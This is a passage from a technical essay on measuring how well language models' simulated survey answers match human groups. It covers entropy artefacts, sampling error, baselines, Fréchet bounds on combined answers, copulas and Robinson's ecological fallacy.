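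Other gaps are too small to support any conclusion. People over 65 are supposedly one of the groups that all the models match poorly. Of the four age bands, j1-grande matches them least well, with a score of 0.791 compared with 0.815 for people under 30. But text-davinci-003's scores for the four bands all lie between 0.696 and 0.702, and its lowest score is for people aged 50 to 64.

### Models that give only the majority answer

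Among ideological groups, text-davinci-003 scored highest with liberals, at 0.721. j1-grande scored higher than that with every group, even though text-davinci-003 was newer and OpenAI had trained it on human feedback. One reason was that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for example, which no large group of Democrats would do.

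Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the model was unlike these groups or was just giving their most common answer every time. They shifted nearly all of each group's responses to its most common answer, so that a 60–40 split became roughly 100–0, and compared the model with the adjusted results. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the adjusted results for liberals and moderates. A comparison based only on majority answers would have rated the model as highly representative of Democrats.

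On a yes-or-no question, a model that always says yes gets a score equal to the share of the group that says yes. If 90% of one group and 60% of another say yes, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, although the model agrees with both majorities. So a model that always gives the same answer will tend to score best with groups whose members agree with one another, provided its answer matches theirs.

### Groups that score well because they are divided

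A model that splits its answers evenly has the opposite effect. If it says yes 50% of the time, it scores 0.6 with a group in which 90% say yes and 0.9 with a group in which 60% do. These scores depend only on how evenly each group is split, so they would be the same whatever the question was about.

The usual measure of this is entropy, which is highest when every option is equally common. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0.97 for a 60–40 split. If a model chooses every option equally often, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a group to the model is the maximum entropy minus the group's entropy, so ranking groups by closeness to the model is the same as ranking them by entropy.

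This matters even when the model's answers aren't split exactly 50/50. A model that says yes 55% of the time scores 0.85 with a group in which 40% say yes and 0.65 with a group in which 90% do. It therefore counts as closer to the first group, although most of that group says no and the model leans towards yes.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found this problem throughout the models of its time. It put 25 census questions to 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The people split almost evenly on some questions, such as their sex, and hardly at all on others, such as whether they had given birth in the past year. But once the researchers had averaged over answer orders, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question.

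The researchers then compared each model with the whole US population, with each of the 50 states and with a hypothetical population whose answers are spread evenly across the options. All the models were closer on average to this uniform population than to any real one. GPT-4 came closest to the US population, but it was closer to that population than to the uniform one on only 6 of the 25 questions. The order of the states by closeness was similar for nearly all the models, and the closest states were those whose answers had the highest entropy.

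The same pattern appears in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. Base models had seemed closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups have the most evenly spread answers within their categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers by age and marital status. For base models, how evenly a group's answers are spread explains the results better than who wrote the training text, because it accounts for both the good and the bad matches without assuming anything about the models' opinions.

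The paper suggests that the liberal lean of models trained on human feedback could also be an artefact, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers left OpenAI's models out of their reanalysis of the Pew data because of the cost, so they never retested text-davinci-003 on the questions where it had appeared liberal. Among the models they did test, three large chat models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) departed from the entropy trend before the correction for answer order. Llama 2 70B Chat returned to the trend after the correction, which suggests that its apparent preference for certain groups came from the order of the answers, but it is Meta's model, so this result is not direct evidence about text-davinci-003.

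The random-order test by Santurkar and colleagues is some evidence that the liberal lean does not come only from a preference for certain letters or positions. When they shuffled the answers, the gap for text-davinci-003 between very liberal and very conservative people grew from 0.050 to 0.064, while the gap for j1-grande shrank from 0.025 to 0.017. They used only one random order per question, so any such preference still affects each question's result. But on yes-or-no questions, a model that always picked "A" would score about 0.5 with every group, because shuffling would make "A" mean yes half the time. A preference for letters alone would therefore not produce a consistent liberal lean on those questions. Spreading probability evenly across the options also cannot explain the lean of a model that puts 99% on one option. The lean of text-davinci-003 was probably real, but its size is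 uncertain because concentrating probability on one answer also affects the score.

One test for the entropy artefact, which needs no new queries, is to reverse the model's answers, so that 55% yes becomes 45% yes, and score the groups again. In the example above, the group at 40% now scores 0.95 and the group at 90% scores 0.55. The first group still ranks higher even though the model's answers now lean the other way, so the original ranking can't have been evidence of a shared opinion. If the ranking reverses when the answers do, it depends on which side the model's answers favour. On a longer scale, reversing means swapping the first option with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

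### From even answers to single answers

Later chat models often share the fault of text-davinci-003 rather than that of the base models. *SimBench* compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the benchmark's score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions tuning lowered the score. The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the gain from tuning was −0.94.

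*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found a similar pattern for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The more divided people were on a question, the more subgroups differed significantly from the model, and on the most divided questions nearly all of them did. If the model had spread its answers evenly across the options, fewer subgroups would have differed from it on the more divided questions. However, counting significant differences is a poor way to rank groups, because the same gap is more likely to be significant in a large group than in a small one.

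In 2026, models still often give the same answer each time they are asked a question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) took 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas each and asked the model each combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. Answers within a simulated group can still vary when each persona always gives the same answer, but all the variety then has to come from differences between personas.

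To see which fault a model has, researchers can look at where its answers are centered and how widely they are spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) separates the overall distance into a mismatch of averages and a mismatch of spread. Huang and Lee's results for vaccine safety show why this is useful, and also where it falls short. The variance ratio in the table is the variance of the model's predictions divided by the variance of the human answers:

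| Model | Wasserstein distance (maximum 4) | Shift in the average | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.67 towards agreement | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 towards disagreement | 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have fairly similar distances but err in opposite directions, and one has far too little variety while the other has too much. For both, the distance equals the shift in the average, which happens when all the necessary movement is in one direction. Gemini 3 Flash has nearly the right average and variance but is still 0.38 away, for a reason visible only in the full row of percentages: it put 63% of people in one category and only 1% in the neutral one, which 26% of the respondents had chosen.

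### Small groups and sampling error

Even a model that matches a group's views exactly will usually appear to be slightly off, because survey percentages are estimates. Suppose a group is split 50–50 and a model says yes 50% of the time. If the survey reached 100 members of the group, the standard error is 5 points. The average error due to chance is about 0.8 times that, so the model will appear to be off by about 4 points on average. With 1,000 respondents, it will appear to be off by about 1.3 points.

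The perfect model therefore scores 0.96 with the small group and 0.987 with the large one. The 0.027 difference is slightly larger than the gap between j1-grande's scores with very conservative and very liberal people. Group sizes in OpinionQA vary greatly. Its smallest survey had 2,524 respondents, so a religion that made up 1% of them would have contributed about 25 people. With 25 people and an even split, the perfect model would be off by 8 points. Unequal survey weights increase this error because they reduce the effective sample size.

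Sampling error lowers a score most when the model is close to the group. If a model is truly 20 points away, sampling error moves the survey result toward the model's answer about as often as away from it, so the errors largely cancel out over many questions. The OpinionQA models were often that far off, so group size probably explains only part of their low scores with small religious groups. Group size will matter more for models that are closer to these groups.

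One remedy is to compare groups at the same size. If one group has 1,000 respondents and the other has 100, the researcher can repeatedly draw 100 people from the larger group, score the model against each draw and average the results. Both groups then have about the same amount of sampling error. Another remedy is to set a minimum group size. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, required at least 30 respondents in each of 169 groups, such as Democrats under 30, and measured the distances between groups over as many as 300 questions. Two random halves of the survey data gave almost the same pattern of distances, with a reliability of at least 0.985 out of 1. Averaging over many questions clearly helps, but this reliability doesn't rule out a penalty for small groups, because a small group will look too far from the others in both halves.

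Splitting a group in half also gives a rough ceiling for a model's score. The researcher divides the respondents at random, treats one half as the model, scores it against the other half and repeats this many times. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this with 85 people who had answered two psychological scales. On a scale measuring belief in a just world, the two halves were 0.05 apart on average, where 1 is the maximum. Simulated samples from 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt were 0.19 away on average. On the other scale, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07.

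The ceiling is slightly too low because each half has only half the respondents. For 100 people who are evenly split, two halves of 50 differ by about 8 points on average, while a perfect model would differ from the full sample by about 4. So a model that scores as well as the other half of the group may still have a real error. Trying many setups and reporting the best one is also risky. Some of Cummins's combinations fell within the human range on the just-world scale, but doing well on that scale didn't predict doing well on the other scale.

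### Baselines, intervals and topics

A baseline is the score that a simple rule would get without any knowledge of the group's opinions, or with very little. For the four-option example at the start of this section, three such rules give these results:

| Answers | Alignment score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.80 | 30% |
| An even spread over the options | 0.83 | 20% |
| The group's most common answer every time | 0.67 | 60% |
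| National percentages of 35, 30, 20 and 15 | 0.95 | 5% |

The model does better than the majority answer but worse than the even spread. Copying the national percentages, which requires no knowledge of the group, does far better than all three. For claims about a particular group, the national percentages are usually the hardest of these baselines to beat, because most groups don't differ much from the country as a whole. If a model can't beat them, its answers may reflect how Americans answer overall, but they add no information about this group.

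*SimBench* builds the even spread into its scoring. It divides the model's total variation distance by the distance an even spread would have, subtracts the result from one and multiplies by 100. In practice, it divides by the even spread's average distance across the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly. A perfect model gets 100 and an even spread gets 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 59% as large as an even spread's. Ten models scored below zero. Those models are now old, but the scale is still easier to read than one on which an even spread can get 0.83.

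The benchmark also shows that some groups are harder to simulate than others, which a single average over all 60 groups in a dataset would hide. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, naming a group instead of the general population lowered the five leading models' scores by 1.2 points for gender, 1.5 for age, 5.0 for political ideology and 9.9 for religious practice.

A claim that a model is closer to one group than to another needs a confidence interval for the difference. Separate intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the difference is clear, since both groups are compared with the same model on the same questions. The interval for the difference usually comes from a bootstrap. The researcher draws respondents at random from the survey, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates both scores and records the difference.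 After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Huang and Lee used 10,000 bootstrap rounds to compare their models with a statistical benchmark.

If the claim is about opinions in general, the questions need resampling too. Pew often asks the same question about a list of things, such as how much each of several factors, including money and exercise, affects happiness, and answers within a list tend to be related. Suppose a model is on average 0.025 closer to one group than to another, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. If all 1,498 questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.017 to 0.033. If they amounted to only 100 independent questions, it would be about −0.004 to 0.054, which includes zero. Resampling whole lists or whole surveys instead of single questions accounts for these relationships.

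An average can also combine opposite results from different topics. Sun and colleagues reported Kullback-Leibler divergences between the answers of GPT-3.5's simulated members of 23 groups and those of real members on ten political questions. The model was much closer to liberals (0.06) than to conservatives (0.44) on climate change, but much closer to conservatives (0.16) than to liberals (0.72) on gender roles. For Black respondents, the divergence was 0.08 on gun regulation and 1.14 on racial diversity. Averaged over the ten questions, the model was closer to conservatives than to liberals, but that result depends on which questions the researchers picked.

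OpinionQA had similar reversals. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion, despite being closer to liberals overall. Santurkar and colleagues measured how often the group closest to a model on a topic was also the closest overall. The average ranged from 39% of topics for the least consistent model to 62% for the most consistent. A statement like "this model represents liberals" leaves out a lot if it holds on only some topics.

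### What current models do

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether current models get the differences between groups right, with very different results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) looked at 382 differences between a group and its national average that were too large to be sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 gave exactly the national figure in 14–20% of these cases. When their estimates differed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87–88% of the time. If estimates equal to the national figure count as half right, the Claude models scored 79–83%, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics and 84% for the study's own specialized model. The specialized model's lead over the Claude models was too small to be certain.

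In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol, answered eight questions as 640 personas. Each model got the direction of demographic differences right in between 29 and 51 of 110 comparisons, while guessing would have given about 55. The low totals may partly reflect cases in which a model gave the same answer for both groups and so showed no difference.

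The studies used different populations and questions, so the contrast between them may have several causes. One may be that the Claude models gave percentages, whereas the six models in the other study gave one answer per persona. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found a large difference between the two methods. On the General Social Survey, models came closer to the human percentages when they stated a distribution (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023) than when they gave single answers (0.056 to 0.090).

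The most useful check therefore depends on how the researcher obtained the answers. For tallies of single answers, the first explanation to rule out is that the model is closest to whichever group is most united. For stated percentages, the main simpler explanations are that the model is repeating the national figures and that the differences come from sampling error. In the European study, the total variation distance for the current models was about 0.06, or 6 points. On an evenly split yes-or-no question with 100 respondents, sampling error alone would put a perfect model off by 4 points on average.

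## Matching each question without matching the people

The alignment score compares answers one question at a time, so a model can score a perfect 1.0 with a group while combining opinions in ways that few people in the group do.

### How many people say yes to both

Suppose a share *p* of a group says yes to one question and a share *q* says yes to another. Write *x* for the unknown share that says yes to both. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

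| | Yes to the second | No to the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first | *x* | *p* − *x* | *p* |
| No to the first | *q* − *x* | 1 − *p* − *q* + *x* | 1 − *p* |
| Total | *q* | 1 − *q* | 1 |

No cell can be negative. So *x* can't be larger than *p* or *q*, and it can't be smaller than zero or than *p* + *q* − 1:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) dates the general theorem to 1951. The share reaches the upper limit when everyone who says yes to the question with fewer yes answers also says yes to the other question. It reaches the lower limit when the two groups who say yes overlap as little as possible.

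Take a group in which 60% say yes to each of two questions, and a model that also gives 60% for each. The share saying yes to both can be anything from 20% to 60%. In this invented case it is 55% in the group, while the model answers each question independently and so has 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%:

| | Group | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 55% | 36% |
| Yes to the first only | 5% | 24% |
| Yes to the second only | 5% | 24% |
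| No to both | 35% | 16% |

The model's alignment score is 1.0, even though 48% of its simulated population gives different answers to the two questions, compared with only 10% of the real group. If the questions are about two gun laws, most of the group wants both or neither, while nearly half of the simulated population wants only one. For the simulated population to match the group, 38% of the simulated people would have to change an answer.

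The distance between the bounds always equals the share of the group that gave the least common answer to either question. When 95% say yes to one question and 90% to the other, between 85% and 90% must say yes to both, so the separate percentages nearly determine the overlap. When both questions split a group evenly, the overlap can be anything from zero to 50%. Single-question percentages are therefore least informative on contentious questions, which are usually the ones people have in mind when they ask whose views a model represents.

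Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. Each new yes-or-no question adds one more percentage but doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so 20 questions have 20 percentages and more than a million combinations. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, point out that a model that closely matches how often each complete set of answers occurs must also be close on every single question, but the reverse isn't true.

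### Older women

The same reasoning applies to groups that overlap. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 are women, 20 are over 65 and 10 are both. Half the women and half the over-65s say yes to a question, as do 50 of the 100 people overall. Both of the following populations fit those facts:

| | People | Number saying yes, case 1 | Number saying yes, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 65 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
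| Women 65 or under | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Men over 65 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Men 65 or under | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The share of older women who say yes can be 0%, 100% or anything in between. A model could match women, men, both age groups and the whole population exactly and still be completely wrong about older women. OpinionQA defines each of its 60 groups by a single trait, so good scores with women and with over-65s wouldn't rule this out.

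Lopsided percentages help here too. If 18 of the 20 over-65s say yes, then at least 8 of the 10 older women must say yes, because only 2 older people say no. The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis applied this arithmetic to census totals in 1953.

A researcher with individual records can count the older women directly, if there are enough of them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from researchers at the company Artificial Societies, generally requires at least 30 people for a comparison. In one of its data sources, only one of 400 combinations of a question and a demographic group had enough respondents, and in another source no combination did.

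### Jev and the linked Pew answers

Wu and Xiao compared the probabilities returned by Jev with the answers of people who had answered several questions in the same Pew survey. They used 20 two-option questions from five surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. In each prompt, they described a respondent drawn at random from one of these surveys and asked how likely that person was to have given each answer. They also told the model not to choose the most correct or socially desirable answer. They averaged three responses to each prompt.

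On six questions, the model had no information about the respondent beyond the survey. Its errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. For instance, it put ownership of retirement accounts at 69.7%, compared with 56.4% in the survey, and the share expecting public education to improve by 2050 at 28.7%, compared with 44.7%.

One of its best results was on whether men and women are similar in what they are good at in the workplace, where it was within 2 points. But that accuracy disappeared when the researchers added the respondent's sex and whether "traditional values" described them well. These are the shares answering "similar":

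| | Survey | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Men with traditional values | 56.3% | 16.0% |
| Men without | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Women with traditional values | 62.4% | 19.7% |
| Women without | 72.7% | 84.7% |

People with traditional values were somewhat less likely to say "similar", and the model exaggerated this difference into a near-total divide. Telling it that the survey took place in September 2017 did not correct the exaggeration.

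In other cases, two views were more weakly linked in the model's answers than in the survey. Among people who expected US race relations to improve by 2050, the odds of expecting better public education were 7.5 times as high as among people who expected race relations to get worse. In the model's answers, they were only 2.6 times as high. This multiple, called an odds ratio, equals 1 when two answers are unrelated. For views on the fairness of the economy and on corporate profits, the odds ratio was 6.7 in the survey and 9.9 in the model's answers. For views on the economy and on labor unions, the two ratios were almost the same, at 2.8 and 2.7.

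Information about whether someone thought the economy was unfair improved the model's predictions of their views on corporate profits, even though the model made the connection between the two opinions too strong.

In the debt example, Wu and Xiao estimated how many people had both credit-card debt and a car loan. They started with the real share of respondents who had investments outside retirement accounts. They then asked Jev how likely investors and non-investors were to have card debt, and how likely each of the four resulting groups was to have a car loan. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the share of people with each combination.

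The model's figure for people with both debts was 16.1%, but the true figure was 28.0%. The separate percentages couldn't have revealed this error because they are consistent with any overlap from 0 to 40.6%. A lender relying on the simulation would have missed more than two-fifths of the people with both debts.

Part of the shortfall came from errors on the individual questions. The model produced too few people with card debt (43.7% instead of 52.1%) and too few with car loans (30.6% instead of 40.6%). If the two debts were unrelated, 13.4% of people would have both under the model's percentages, and 21.1% would under the survey's. This difference accounts for 7.7 of the 11.9 missing points. The other 4.2 are missing because the model linked the debts too weakly.

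Total error alone would have given a misleading impression of progress. When the researchers let the model use its card-debt answer to predict the car loan, its total error across all combinations fell from 15.3% to 13.5%. But its estimate of the share with both debts became slightly less accurate, falling from 16.9% to 16.1%.

These results come from one version of one model. The researchers also chose some of the questions after seeing earlier results, so the study shows that such errors happen but not how often.

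### Reversing the order of the questions

Wu and Xiao could also detect some errors without using any human answers. They had the model predict the car loan first and the card debt second, and also switched the order of two questions about race. The order in which an analyst tabulates real people's answers makes no difference, but switching the order of the model's predictions changed 8.8% of the simulated population in the debt case and 11.9% in the race case.

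If this difference is *D*, the two orders' errors from the same target must add up to at least *D*, so the larger error must be at least *D*/2. It equals *D*/2 only when both errors do. Distances on a map work the same way. If two towns are 12 miles apart, nobody can be less than 6 miles from both, and only someone exactly halfway between them is 6 miles from each.

At least one order was therefore wrong by 4.4% or more in the debt case and by about 6% or more in the race case, whatever the true population looked like. A researcher willing to accept errors of up to 5% would know from the race result that at least one order was unacceptable.

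The check can't show which order is better, and passing it is little evidence of accuracy. On race, the actual errors were 30.7% and 24.2%, far above the guaranteed minimum. The researchers also tried predicting the last two answers without using either to predict the other. That method always gives the same population in both orders, so it passes the check, but its error was still 23.1%.

### Assuming that the answers are unrelated

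Often no survey has asked the same people both questions. Statisticians who combine separate surveys, a practice called statistical matching, look for something both surveys recorded, such as age or income. They then commonly assume that the two answers are unrelated among people who are alike in that respect. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes this assumption, called conditional independence, as heavily used in practice.

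The extra information can narrow the bounds even without the assumption. Suppose the group with 60% yes on each question consists of two halves. In one half, 90% say yes to each question, and in the other, 30% do. The overlap must lie between 80% and 90% in the first half and between 0 and 30% in the second, so it lies between 40% and 60% overall, compared with 20% to 60% without the split. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) gives the general version of this result.

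The analyst has to add the assumption to get a single figure. The overlap is then 81% in one half and 9% in the other, an average of 45%. That is closer to the group's actual 55% than the 36% from treating everyone alike, but it is still wrong, and the analyst can't tell this from the available percentages.

In the debt example, the assumption works badly. When applied to the survey's own percentages for investors and non-investors, it gives an overlap of 21.2%, almost the same as multiplying the overall percentages. The real figure is higher because card debt and car loans are positively associated within both groups, with odds ratios of 2.7 and 3.7. Knowing who had investments didn't narrow the bounds either.

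Wu and Xiao set out what each kind of human data can establish. Applied to their cases, it comes to this:

| Data about people | What the data determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Even the single-question errors, which reached 23.5 points |
| Percentages for a starting question | The shares for that question | Its links to other answers, which the model must supply (errors of 4–12% remained in four pairs) |
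| One person's recorded answer | That answer | How people who gave it tend to answer the next question |
| Separate percentages for the two debts | A range for the overlap | Where in the range from 0 to 40.6% it lies |
| Each debt linked to investments, but not to the other debt | A range that may be narrower | The overlap itself, unless the analyst assumes conditional independence (21.2%) |
| All three answers linked | The overlap, 28.0%, apart from sampling error | Whether it is the same in other populations |

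Even a small linked sample can help a lot. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls such data "glue" and uses the bounds to judge whether it is worth collecting. Its example is a HarperCollins survey that recorded both e-reader ownership and weekly reading time. The researchers split the survey in two, deleted a different answer from each half and calculated the bounds for the six combinations. The bounds were 16 to 17 points wide, which suggested that linked answers would add a good deal.

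People who simulate surveys can make the conditional independence assumption without noticing. If a researcher gives a model a persona and samples its answer to each question separately, the answers are related only through the persona. *Probable but Not Valid* measured the effect in fourteen models that return probabilities. Drawing each answer at random from those probabilities brought the percentages for single questions closer to the human ones than rounding to the expected answer did. But it weakened the match with the human pattern of correlations for every model, by more than half for seven of them.

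### Simulated people who are too consistent

Simulated answers can also be too strongly correlated, even when only the persona connects them. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real survey respondents. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people. Party identification also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The figures were highest for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was the most advanced of the three models and the only one that answered all the questions together.

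The researchers then adjusted the simulated answers so that the percentages for each question matched the survey. On one survey, the correlations between opinions on unrelated subjects were still 1.5 times too strong for one model and 2.4 times too strong for another. Both models' answers therefore lean towards the upper bound in the earlier example, where the same 60% of people say yes to everything.

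Making the answers more random weakens the correlations, but it also makes the simulated people's answers unstable. Bang and colleagues found this when they raised the temperature, added life stories or told the model that people hold mixed views. With Qwen3.8-27B, between 15% and 18% of answers switched sides when the researchers asked again, compared with 8% among real people asked twice, ten days apart.

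Their own method gives each persona lasting differences from its party's usual views, such as being more conservative than fellow Democrats on climate. On the same survey, personas built this way gave answers about as stable as people's, and the correlations between unrelated subjects were only about 10% too strong. The overall error in the correlations was still about one and a half times the difference between the correlations in two samples of real people.

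Chidichimo and colleagues found that most models were more consistent than people even within a single question. People gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, one of them 99% of the time. When the wording changed but the meaning didn't, people's answers agreed about 85% of the time, while eight of the models never changed theirs.

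*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for generating artificial data. The copula gives each artificial person a set of correlated random numbers, one per question, and converts them into answers that match the percentages among real respondents. If 60% of real respondents said yes to a question, the lowest 60% of the numbers for that question become yes. The correlations also come from the real respondents.

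The human data were 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work. The overall score combined five comparisons, including single-question percentages and correlations, with 1 as the maximum:

| Source of the answers | Overall score | Match with the pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The real answers of 100 of the employees | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Copula based on the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
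| Best language model overall (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real percentages | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the problem most clearly. Its artificial people match the survey almost perfectly on every question, but the relationships between their answers are meaningless. Chidichimo and colleagues found the same problem in personality data. Independent draws and a copula both reproduced the percentages closely, but the average error in the correlations between traits was 0.17 for the independent draws and 0.04 for the copula.

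The tie between the copula and the best language model reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, because the copula used linked answers from 163 people who had taken the same survey, while the models received only eleven facts about each person they were simulating. Researchers may not need the language model if they have such linked answers, but they can't build the copula without them.

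The score also becomes unreliable near the top of its range. In the follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, a second sample of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average against the first 100, and eight language models scored higher. Correlations estimated from 100 people are noisy, so a model can outscore a second sample of real people by luck or because its correlations are less noisy than theirs. On the single-question percentages, which are less noisy, the second sample scored 0.99 and no language model exceeded 0.90.

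Huang and colleagues train one model to get the percentages right and another to get the relationships between answers right. The first uses single answers to learn how common each answer is. The second uses complete questionnaires to learn which answers go together, then generates up to 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. A program adjusts the weights of these questionnaires until their percentages match the first model's. For example, if half the questionnaires contain a yes to a question and the target is 60%, those questionnaires count 1.2 times and the others 0.8 times. Because the program weights whole questionnaires, the answers within each one stay together.

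The method was tested on surveys of personal values and of teachers' confidence, using countries or sets of questions that were new to the models. In all twelve tests, it reproduced combinations of related answers better than training on single questions or having one model answer the questions in sequence. On single questions, it was usually about as accurate as the best alternative. It needs linked human answers for training, although 1,000 respondents were enough for a clear improvement in one test.

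### When single-question percentages are enough

Many uses don't involve combinations of answers. One is checking whether a model's answer to each question is closer to those of liberals or conservatives, and the Fréchet bounds don't affect that comparison.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same is true of any quantity that is a sum of separate contributions from each question, including averages and average total scores. In the example with 60% yes on two questions, the average number of yes answers is 1.2 per person for both the group and the model, even though the overlap is 55% for the group and 36% for the model. *Answering the persona, not the person* likewise describes simulated respondents as potentially useful for trying out question wordings, comparing broad segments of a population and finding ideas to test on people.

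For such purposes, simulating individuals may not be the best method. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared panels of simulated people with asking the same model directly how common each answer was. Asking directly reduced the error against published survey percentages from 12.39 to 6.27 and was more accurate in all nine matched comparisons.

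But some quantities that look like simple totals depend on which traits occur together in the same person. Suppose half of a shop's 100 customers buy once a month and half buy three times, and half of the 100 would pay $10 an item. At that price, the shop sells 50 items a month if only the occasional buyers will pay and 150 if only the frequent ones will, even though the separate percentages are the same in both cases.

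Even then, the bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a lender needs to act only if more than 45% of people have both card debt and a car loan. The separate percentages in the Pew survey show that the overlap can't exceed 40.6%, so the lender doesn't need to act.

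## Correlations between groups and Robinson's fallacy

One group's percentages can't show which answers go together in the same person. Percentages for many groups can't reliably show this either, even if the groups with more support for one policy also have more support for another. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed that a correlation across groups can be several times as strong as the correlation across the people in them, and can even have the opposite sign.

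### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

Robinson used US census figures for 97 million people aged 10 or over. The census recorded race, birthplace and literacy for the same people, so he could calculate the correlation across persons. He also calculated the ecological correlation, which uses only the percentages for each area, for the 48 states and for the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means they show no linear relationship.

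| | Across persons | Across states | Across divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. The correlation across persons is low because most Black people could read and write, and most illiterate people were white. Someone who mistook 0.946 for the correlation across persons would think that race almost determined literacy.

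The second row is worse, because the sign changes. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. (Researchers who checked the state data in 2011 found an error and corrected the −0.526 to −0.46, which doesn't affect the argument.)

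Robinson's explanation starts from the marginal totals. In New England, 76,000 of 6,702,000 people were Black (1.1%) and 244,000 were illiterate (3.6%). The ecological correlation uses only those two percentages from New England. The correlation across persons also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000. The two percentages would be the same if none of the Black residents had been illiterate, or if all 76,000 had been.

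Robinson listed well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that relied on ecological correlations, and argued that the researchers really wanted to learn about individuals. Others had seen the problem before him. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and credits Hanan Selvin with naming it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

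### How the correlations are related

Robinson also gave a formula connecting three correlations. Write *r* for the correlation across all persons, *r*ₑ for the ecological correlation, and *r*w for the correlation within areas, which compares people only with others in their own area. Then

*r*ₑ = *k*₁ × *r* − *k*₂ × *r*w

where *k*₁ = 1 / (ηX ηY) and *k*₂ = √(1 − ηX²) √(1 − ηY²) / (ηX ηY).

The two η values measure how much the areas differ on each trait. The square of η is the share of a trait's variance that lies between areas. For illiteracy, this share is 0 if every area has the same rate, and 1 if everyone is illiterate in some areas and nobody is in the others.

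Here is an invented example with two survey questions and two groups of 100 people:

| | Yes to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | No to both | Yes to each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Group 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50% |

Group 1 has more yes answers on both questions, so the ecological correlation is +1. (With two groups that differ on both questions, it must be +1 or −1, because two points always lie on a line.) But 160 of the 200 people gave different answers to the two questions. If the answers were unrelated, 25% of people would say yes to both, and only 10% do. The difference is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. Dividing it by 0.25, the variance of an evenly split yes-or-no answer, gives a correlation across persons of −0.6.

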